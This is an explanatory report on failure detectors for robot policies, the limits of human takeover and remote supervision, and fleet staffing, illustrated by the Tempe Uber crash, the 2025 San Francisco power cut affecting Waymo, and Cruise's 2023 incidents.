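*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the guaranteed rates hold in 14 simulated test set-ups. A standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in 57 to 71% of the set-ups on familiar tasks, and in at most 21% on new tasks. The threshold can miss its target even on familiar tasks because the guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets, and any one set may be unrepresentative.

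Their own method uses recorded failures as well as successes. It sets a limit on false alarms and a minimum share of failures to catch in time, and allows at most a 10% chance that an unlucky calibration set causes it to miss either target. On familiar tasks, it met both targets every time it produced a threshold. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86% of cases. For 4 to 7 of the 14 set-ups, depending on the target, the data could not support the requested rates, so the method produced no threshold, which an operator would learn before deployment.

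### Detectors for current robot policies

Many of the newest detectors monitor vision-language-action models (VLAs), general-purpose policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Others monitor policies trained for a single task. Some detectors learn only from successful runs, so engineers don't have to make a robot fail on purpose to train them.

Römer and colleagues tested a detector of this kind on five single-task policies. In simulation, robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object into place. Real robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair. The detector combines the entropy of the planned actions with the distance between recent observations and those from successful runs.

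| Alarm rule | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, more sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% of the time limit |
| Both scores high, conformal threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score high, conformal threshold | 98% | 82% | 8% |

The more sensitive threshold has no conformal guarantee. The conformal thresholds were set for false-alarm rates of 1 to 10%, with an average target of 5.5%, but even the rule that required both scores to be high had a rate of 16%, probably because many test runs took place in altered conditions that the calibration runs didn't include. ThriftyDAgger requests help when either score is high, and the last row shows how many false alarms that can cause when the thresholds don't suit the conditions.

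Xu and colleagues also trained only on successes. They scored detection by averaging the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would give 50%. Their best scores were about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot.

Seligmann and colleagues built a detector that combines distance from the training data with the consistency of successive plans. They tested it using two vision-language-action models (VLAs) on six real tasks, with about 80 runs of each. It added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each decision. It did well on some tasks and much less well on others, and they say it can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

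*SAFE* (2025) also uses failures to train its detector, a small network that takes a VLA's internal features as input. These features look alike in failed runs even when the tasks differ. In simulated tasks that the detector had not trained on, a failed run scored higher than a successful one about 78% of the time. The real-robot tests covered 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures of each. The paper says it is unclear how well such detectors carry over from simulation to reality, which a team with only simulated failures would need to know.

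SAFE labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the normal movements before anything went wrong. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) show in *FailureSpot* that this can make alarms come too early or too late. They first train a detector on signs of failure in the planned actions, such as very small movements when a robot freezes and large, inconsistent ones when it loses control. People then mark the moment of failure only in the runs where the detector is least certain.

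Podolinsky and colleagues train their detector only on what happens before the failure. They count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. The table gives the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score at most 20%.

| Tasks | Podolinsky and colleagues | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, familiar | 67.8% | 62.5% |
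| Simulated, requiring a new skill | 39.0% | 30.1% |
| Real robot, familiar | 47.6% | 44.5% |
| Real robot, new | 25.8% | 25.1% |

On new tasks with a real robot, which is where a supervisor most needs a warning, both detectors were only slightly better than random alarms. An alarm at the moment of failure counts as on time, so even when a detector caught a failure, a person may have had no time to act. The other studies mostly measure the time from the start of the run to the alarm, which doesn't show how many seconds remained before the failure. All these results come from robots handling or pushing objects, not from vehicles in traffic.

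### How many alarms are real

When failures are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Let $\pi$ be the share of stretches of work that would end in failure, $d$ the share of failures that the detector catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to find the share of alarms that are real:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

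Suppose one stretch in 1,000 would fail, and the detector catches 95% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 stretches there are 100 failures, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms in the other 99,900 stretches. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are real.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarms must be as few as the failures caught:

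$$f = \frac{\pi d}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.999} \approx 0.00095$$

That is 0.095%, or about one false alarm in 1,050 normal stretches.

| False-alarm rate | Alarms per 100,000 stretches | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,090 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 1,094 | 8.7% |
| 0.095% | 190 | 50% |

If each stretch lasts 30 seconds, the 5% detector calls a person about six times an hour, but only about one call every nine hours is for a real failure.

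Published tests can hide this problem because they contain so many failures. Half of the real-world runs in the SAFE tests failed, and at that rate 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Calibration is also much harder when the target false-alarm rate is low. To guarantee a rate of 0.095%, the simple conformal method needs more than 1,050 successful stretches, while the studies that trained only on successes often used between 10 and 50 runs.

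A second check can reduce false alarms. Suppose a slower model reviews each alarm and keeps 95% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. If its mistakes are independent of the detector's, about 27% of the remaining alarms are real, and the two together still catch 90% of failures. In practice, both are likely to be wrong in the same unusual situations, so the gain will be smaller.

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth answering. When it sounds, the probability of failure is 1.9% rather than 0.1%, far above the takeover threshold of 0.1% in the earlier cost example. But that calculation assumes that the supervisor responds to a real alarm just as quickly after about fifty false ones.

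## What human supervisors can and cannot do

An alarm prevents an accident only if someone notices it, understands the situation and responds correctly in the time left. The takeover rule reduces all this to the probability that the human takes control in time. Most evidence about this probability comes from driving simulators, where researchers can repeat the same emergency without hurting anyone.

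### How long a takeover takes

In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the participant reads, watches a film or does nothing. Then an alert sounds or a hazard appears. The takeover time runs from that moment until the participant brakes, steers or presses a button to take control.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies of takeover time, which had 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover times for 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Drivers in the slowest condition had a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

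That standard deviation measures variation between conditions, not between people. But in groups that were slower on average, individual times also varied more. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that takeover times are usually skewed, with some drivers needing much longer than the average. A warning just long enough for the average driver will be too short for many others.

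| Time | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s, the overall average | 38 m | 83 m |
| 3.61 s, the average with a handheld device | 50 m | 110 m |
| 7 s, a common warning time in experiments | 97 m | 214 m |
| 10 s | 139 m | 306 m |

The car travels the distances in the first two rows before the driver does anything. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², adds 14 metres at 50 km/h and 67 metres at 110 km/h, so an average driver needs about 52 metres in total to stop from 50 km/h and 150 metres from 110 km/h.

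Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which is better evidence of cause and effect:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a mounted screen | 0.29 s slower |
| Longer warning | 1.35 s slower |
| Alert with sound instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |
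| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s faster |

The results for closed eyes, sound and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers take over more slowly after a longer warning because they use some of the extra time to check their mirrors and settle into position. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites evidence that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover. At that rate, lengthening the warning from 4 to 10 seconds would slow the takeover by 1.2 to 1.8 seconds but still give the driver at least 4 more seconds to steer or brake.

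*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. It also found faster takeovers in heavier traffic, whereas the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found that the presence of traffic slowed drivers by about half a second.

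The average of 2.72 seconds may be too low, because the studies left out participants who never responded. It may also be too high for some drivers. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers that averaged about 1.14 seconds.

### Why attention declines

Participants in these experiments usually know that they will soon have to take over. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) and *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant took over nine times, and every request came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) gave its 37 participants 4, 8 or 12 seconds' warning and displayed a countdown. A person supervising a reliable machine may wait days or weeks for the first real emergency, and none of these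 experiments reproduces that wait.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, is the classic account of the problem. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask the person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot watch for unlikely faults, so automatic alarms have to do it, although someone must still notice when the alarms fail.

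People also lose the skills they need to take over. After months of monitoring, an experienced plant operator may control the plant like a beginner, overshooting and then correcting instead of making a few well-judged adjustments. A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so it requires more skill than normal operation.

Understanding the situation takes time too. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds must act on very little information.

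Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". This is difficult for robots trained to tolerate differences from their simulator. If a policy adapts smoothly to a weakening motor, its supervisor may see nothing wrong until the motor can no longer support the load. A display of how much the policy is compensating would help the supervisor notice the fault earlier.

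Research on driver assistance has found similar lapses of attention. With hands-off assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must still watch the road. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises evidence that drivers using this assistance look around more, look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at safety-critical areas.

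Drivers' attention doesn't always get steadily worse as they use driving assistance. In one experiment in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 45 drivers looked away from the road about 20% of the time while the assistance was on, with no significant change over five drives. Five drives are too few to show what happens after a year. But even if the rate stays at 20%, there is a one-in-five chance that the driver will be looking away when a hazard appears at a random moment.

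The decline in attention can cancel much of the benefit of a more reliable machine. In an invented example, a machine fails once every 100 hours and its supervisor catches 95% of the failures. Over 10,000 hours, there are 100 failures and 5 accidents. Engineers then make the machine ten times more reliable. The supervisor now sees a failure only once every 1,000 hours and catches 60% of them, so the same period has 10 failures and 4 accidents. A team therefore cannot assume that a supervisor's performance with an early version will hold for a later one.

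### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo being tested by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. One employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), attributes the crash to design decisions, poor oversight and human inattention, not to a reality gap. The crash is therefore evidence about supervision rather than simulation training.

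The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

| Time before impact | Speed | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 71 km/h | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 72 km/h | Label switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Looking down |
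| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Plans to steer round an unknown object partly in its lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 s | – | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer |

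The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing. Each time her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it often treated her as a stationary object. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to look out for them.

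Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from reacting violently to false alarms. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the crash, not just make it less severe. Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system active and no response from the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

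The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She had already completed this route 73 times with the system driving.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It calculated that full braking had to begin within 3.5 seconds of the system's first detection, or within 1.9 seconds after the car left a bend. Drivers in the partial-automation studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed took an average of 2.14 seconds to respond. Even careful monitoring would therefore have left little margin, although Uber's operators should have been faster because they were required to keep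 their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

The alert came far too late to help. Earlier in the trip, the operator took control three seconds after a different alert. At 72 km/h, the car travels 60 metres in that time and needs about another 22 to stop, so she would have needed the alert more than four seconds before the impact.

The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the operator was distracted by her phone and failed to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The remaining operator also had to record events on a tablet, which meant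 looking away from the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

Uber later put a second person back in the car, added live monitoring of the operator's attention and removed the braking delay. It also changed how the software tracks people. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, earlier than most operators could have braked even if they were paying attention.

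### What prompts people to step in

Even an attentive supervisor has to decide that something is wrong. The pilot study for *Q-OIL* gives some evidence of how people decide. Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm while it was learning on three manipulation tasks, for 24 runs in total. They watched two camera views and could take over with a hand controller at any time.

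The researchers trained a reference policy for each task so they could judge the robot's situation at each step. This assigned every state $s$ a value $V^*(s)$, which is higher when a good policy could reach the goal in fewer steps. They then tested two explanations of why people step in.

If people react to a single bad action, the robot's actions should look worse at the moments when people take over. But the value of the robot's action, compared with the best available one, was nearly the same at those moments as at others. If people react to a lack of progress, the change in value over the last $k$ steps should be low before a takeover:

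$$\text{progress} = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$$

It was, for every participant and every task. People tended to take over when the robot had stalled or was losing ground.

Progress only roughly predicted when people intervened, leaving much of their timing unexplained. On held-out data, a rule based on progress identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45% for a rule based on bad actions. But people actually intervened at only 17.5% of the moments the progress rule picked.

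The corrections were often poor. The researchers scored each action $a$ in state $s$ by dividing the number of steps to the goal after taking it, $n(s,a)$, by the number after the best action, $n(s,a^*)$. A perfect action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. Corrections scored 3.16 on average, compared with 1.91 for human demonstrations of the whole task. In 30% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from its goal. Even so, the human's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

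These results come from eight people and simulated tabletop tasks. The hand controller only let participants move the robot in three directions and open or close its gripper, which may explain some of the clumsy corrections. More importantly, the protocol told participants to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, and this instruction may have partly produced the main finding. Nobody was in danger, and people may watch for different signs when a robot could hurt someone.

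If the finding holds more widely, supervisors will help a robot that hesitates but may not help one that is moving smoothly towards an accident. The pilot study did not test this directly. Its value $V^*$ comes from a policy that has already learned what leads to failure, so $V^*$ can fall before anything looks wrong. A human supervisor mostly sees whether the machine is making progress on its task. In Tempe, the car kept an almost constant speed from 5.6 to 2.5 seconds before the impact, and nothing in its motion would have made the operator look up.

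Some errors in machines trained in simulation produce smooth movement, such as a vehicle never slowing down for pedestrians. Supervisors may not step in because the machine seems to be working, so intervention counts will tend to overstate how much of the risk comes from slow or stuck robots. Supervisors need displays and alarms that show hazards separately from progress, and training that includes smooth runs that end in failure.

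### Supervisors at a distance

Remote supervisors have the same limits of attention and know less about what is happening. According to *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a remote driver finds it very hard to judge speed, acceleration and the slope of the road, and cannot feel how the pedals respond. Network delay makes this worse, because the picture is out of date when it reaches the driver and the driver's command takes time to reach the vehicle.

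If the two delays add up to 0.3 seconds, the vehicle travels another 4 metres at 50 km/h, or 9 metres at 110 km/h, before it responds to what the remote driver sees. That distance matters when steering round an obstacle, but understanding an unfamiliar scene usually takes much longer than the signal delay. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the vehicle sends a notification, and the operator checks and confirms it, connects to the vehicle and assesses the situation before sending any command. If checking and connecting took 3 seconds and assessment took 8, a vehicle still moving at 50 km/h would cover about 157 metres before the first command took effect, including the 0.3-second delay.

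Those times are invented, and real ones depend on the network, the display and the place. Experiments can also make remote operation look easier than it is. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways of guiding a vehicle through road works with 23 participants, most of them young. The road was nearly straight, each participant had a single monitor, and there was no network delay. The study's designers describe the results as a best-case baseline.

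*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence about training. It found that remote drivers on real streets in Las Vegas braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience. A safety driver could intervene in those trials, so smoother control does not prove that remote drivers can manage an emergency alone.

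An operator planning remote supervision should measure the full time from the notification to a correct command, using scenes the staff have never seen. The slowest responses and worst network delays matter more than the averages. Until those measurements exist, it is safer to assume that a remote person cannot prevent a crash seconds away, and to have the vehicle slow down or stop before it requests help.

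### Roles in which people do well

In Tempe and in the vigilance studies, people had to watch continuously for something rare. People perform much better when the machine alerts them early with a specific request. People answering ThriftyDAgger's requests got more robot tasks done than people who watched constantly, and well-timed requests reduced the workload of people supervising the Spot robot.

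Drivers do much better when they have enough warning before taking over. Studies reviewed by Liang and colleagues recommend between 5 and 15 seconds, depending on the situation. On average, the recommended warning allowed 2.65 seconds for the takeover and another 6 seconds for what came next. In those 8.65 seconds, a car travels 120 metres at 50 km/h and 264 metres at 110 km/h. Liang and colleagues report doubts about the common 7-second warning, which can leave drivers with a poor understanding of the traffic around them. But if a warning comes very early, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore favour warnings that adapt to the driver and the situation, though researchers have yet to establish how to set them.

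Practice also helps. The one-second improvement between a first and second takeover is one of the larger effects that Zhang and colleagues found, and it requires only a training session. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. She added that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

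In remote assistance, a person answers bounded questions instead of controlling the machine continuously. For example, a stationary car might send a request to cross a solid line to pass a parked van. Because the car is stationary, a ten-second wait for an answer delays the passengers but doesn't bring the car closer to danger. *Guiding, not Driving* follows this approach with a command-based interface.

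The evidence for these roles comes mostly from short sessions with frequent requests. It supports relying on people to answer questions and resolve delays, provided the machine can wait safely, but not to catch a sudden failure after hours of smooth running. Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, to failures that develop within seconds. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system.

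## Supervising a fleet from a distance

A person who only answers questions can supervise many machines, because few of them need an answer at any one moment. Robotaxi companies therefore pool their remote staff, and software sends each vehicle's request for help to someone who is free and trained to handle it. The number of people needed depends on how often requests arrive and how long each takes to answer, but even more on whether they arrive at different times.

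### How many people a fleet needs

Suppose 1,000 vehicles each send one request every two hours, and each request takes a person one minute. The fleet sends 500 requests an hour, which is 500 minutes of work every 60 minutes, so about 8.3 people are busy on average.

Nine people could just keep up if the requests came at even intervals. Real requests bunch together by chance, so some vehicles would have to wait. Queueing theory has a standard formula for this, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. With an average of $a$ people busy and $c$ people on duty, the probability that a new request has to wait is

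$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-a}}$$

If an answer takes $s$ on average, the average wait is $P_{\text{wait}}\,s/(c-a)$. The formula assumes that vehicles ask independently of one another, and that most answers are short but a few are much longer. For the example fleet it gives:

| People on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait | Requests that wait over 30 s |
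|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 68 s | 54% |
| 10 | 49% | 18 s | 21% |
| 12 | 18% | 3 s | 3% |
| 14 | 5% | 0.6 s | 0.3% |

Twelve people would be a reasonable choice, although each would be idle about 30% of the time. Filling one seat day and night takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five employees who each spend 35 hours a week at the desk. Twelve seats therefore need about 58 employees.

Larger fleets need fewer people per vehicle because chance variations in workload partly cancel out. If the vehicles are similar, a fleet of 100 needs three people to keep waits about as short as twelve people can for a fleet of 1,000.

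This advantage disappears when something makes every vehicle request help at once. If all 1,000 vehicles send a request within five minutes, 1,000 minutes of work arrive in that time, and keeping up takes 200 people. The small fleet would need 20 people for its 100 vehicles, which is the same proportion. With only 12 people, the large fleet would need 83 minutes to answer every request, even if no vehicle sent a second one, and the average wait would be about 39 minutes.

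### Why vehicles ask at the same time

Human drivers react to a strange junction in many different ways, but cars running the same policy have the same gaps in their training and the same threshold for requesting help. A situation that one car can't handle will therefore probably cause problems for the others. Training data contains few examples of rare events, and some, such as floods and power cuts, affect a whole city at once. A faulty software update or an oversensitive alarm can also trigger requests across the fleet.

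Even a weak tendency to ask together matters in a large fleet. Let $N$ be the number of vehicles, $p$ the probability that a given vehicle needs help at a given moment, and $\rho$ the correlation between any two vehicles. The variance of the number needing help is

$$N p (1-p)\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]$$

In the example, $N$ is 1,000 and $p$ is 1/120. If the vehicles are independent, the standard deviation is 2.9, and a busy moment two standard deviations above the average needs about 14 people. With a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation is 9.5 and the same calculation gives 27 people. An operator could watch the fleet for months without noticing such a small correlation. The correlation is also likely to vary, staying near zero on most days and rising very high on a few.

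### What remote staff at robotaxi companies do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the senator's office. They were more open about what the staff may do:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Whether they can move the vehicle | Where they work |
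|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | Only from a fast road onto the shoulder, at 3 km/h | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, restart the system | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 16 km/h | Texas, California |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No | United States |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the car's usual limits | No | Michigan |
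| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | No | Texas, Pennsylvania |

Most of this supervision is remote assistance. Tesla uses remote driving as a last resort, and its staff may begin only when the car is stationary. Waymo's staff have a tool for moving a car onto the shoulder, but as of February 2026 they had used it only in training. Waymo also told the senator in its letter that some American and Chinese companies use remote driving, but Waymo competes with them, so its letter is weak evidence of how they do it.

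The companies say their vehicles can cope if remote staff don't answer. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that a truck that gets no reply should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and will take robotaxis out of service if there are too few people to support them. This is a sensible precaution for any operator because it limits how many vehicles can request help at once.

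Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 people on duty worldwide for some 3,000 vehicles. That is one person for every 43 vehicles, so at most 2.3% of the fleet could have someone's attention at once. The share could be higher among cars on the road, since some of the fleet is always parked or charging.

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, said in November 2023 that its cars were in a remote-assistance session 2 to 4% of the time, and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would keep 20 to 40 people busy, several times more than in the staffing example above. Waymo has not published its rate, so these figures do not show that its cars need less help than Cruise's did.

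Waymo says that the average time from a request to an answer is "a matter of seconds", that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone replies, and that requests per mile have fallen over time. Tesla disclosed neither its request rate nor its delays. Both companies train their driving systems on large amounts of real driving as well as in simulation.

### Distance, delay and wrong answers

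Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants overseas. Senator Markey's office objects that signals take longer to reach them. The median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds for staff abroad and 150 for those in the United States. Markey asked federal regulators to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

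An extra tenth of a second matters in remote driving, but much less when someone is responding to a request for help from a car that still controls its own motion. By comparison, cutting the staff from twelve people to ten in the staffing example adds about 15 seconds to the average wait. Staff abroad may also know less about the roads where the cars drive. Waymo requires staff in the Philippines to hold a Philippine driving licence and trains them in US road rules, but does not require a US licence.

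Quick answers can also be wrong. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus displaying its stop sign after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. This safeguard is probably least reliable when it is most needed, because vehicles often request help when they cannot assess the situation themselves. A vehicle can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but it may have no basis for rejecting a wrong answer about whether a bus is loading children.

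### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also ask a remote assistant to confirm it is safe to cross and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

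Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city's records, in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), add what happened to the emergency services:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo's cars detect the first dark traffic lights |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
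| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire engine, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

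Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars entered the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes when, by the commission's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, although some news reports describe these stops as 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo points out that the total also includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

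More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and emergency workers moved two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026), but the city's records show emergency workers moving cars in at least four incidents.

Waymo reported that its cars had no notable trouble at dark traffic lights for the first five hours. Problems began when requests arrived faster than people could answer them. If each of the 829 cars had asked once in the same five minutes, and each answer had taken a minute, Waymo would have needed 166 people, more than twice the number it later reported having on duty worldwide. Waiting cars also held up other traffic, including other Waymo cars. None of these accounts attributes the stoppages to a reality gap. The driving system could usually cross a dark junction, but its cautious rule for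 asking permission produced too many requests for so large a fleet.

The company's telephone line for emergency workers was also overwhelmed. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent 156 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The total is equivalent to about half of one person's time over the five hours, so a few people assigned only to this line could probably have answered most of the calls promptly. A fleet operator should not count on moving staff from answering vehicles to answering the telephone, because both jobs are likely to require more people in the same emergency.

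### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests from its cars. Staff can now mark an area as having a power cut, and the cars there use that information to cross dark junctions with fewer requests. An alarm also warns the company when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. In the staffing example, one person's decision could replace up to 1,000 separate answers. But a wrong decision would give every car in the area false information, so it deserves a more careful check than an answer to one car.

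At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for its poor communication. It said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but did not say by how much. Its product director said the location of the remote staff had played no part in the failure, and that the company could add more staff as demand rose. According to The Voice of San Francisco, another manager said Waymo had delayed suspending service so that passengers could reach their destinations. According to a summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, the company declined to give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles or to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

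The city agencies want companies to write emergency plans and practise them with local authorities, with requirements that increase as the fleet grows. Larger fleets need more preparation because more vehicles can request help at the same time. A small fleet that blocks a few streets is a nuisance, but a much larger one with the same software could block evacuation routes after an earthquake.

### New cities and the safety record

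An expanding fleet meets situations its policy has not learned to handle. By August 2026, Waymo had driverless cars in 15 US cities, and they kept running into unexpected situations, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). That March, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

Cars in a new city can overload a pool of remote staff even if they are a small part of the fleet. Suppose 900 cars in familiar cities each request help once every two hours, and 100 cars in a new city each request it once every 20 minutes. The new city then accounts for 300 of the 750 requests an hour. At one minute per request, the fleet needs 12.5 people on average, so a staff of twelve would fall further behind every hour. An operator should therefore measure the request rate separately in each city and add cars to a city only as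 its rate falls.

Waymo's reported crash record is much better than its performance in the power cut. Waymo calculates that over their first 127 million driverless miles (204 million km), its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, and 88% fewer in San Francisco. The distance is still too short to establish how the cars compare on deaths alone, which are much rarer.

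Crash figures also leave out most of the harm that poor remote supervision causes. The car that delayed the ambulance by 40 minutes may not have hit anything. A company can have a good crash record and still have too few people supervising its cars, so regulators need figures for both crashes and blocked roads.

### Cruise in 2023

Cruise's cars were blocking streets before the company's most serious crash. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to offer paid rides in San Francisco at all hours. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency workers and stalled at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. At the time, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it arranged for Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026).

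On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 6 metres. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and directed the car to pull over. Pulling over was meant to make the car safer, but the safe response was to stay where it was. Someone supervising remotely would have had only seconds to understand the scene and stop the car.

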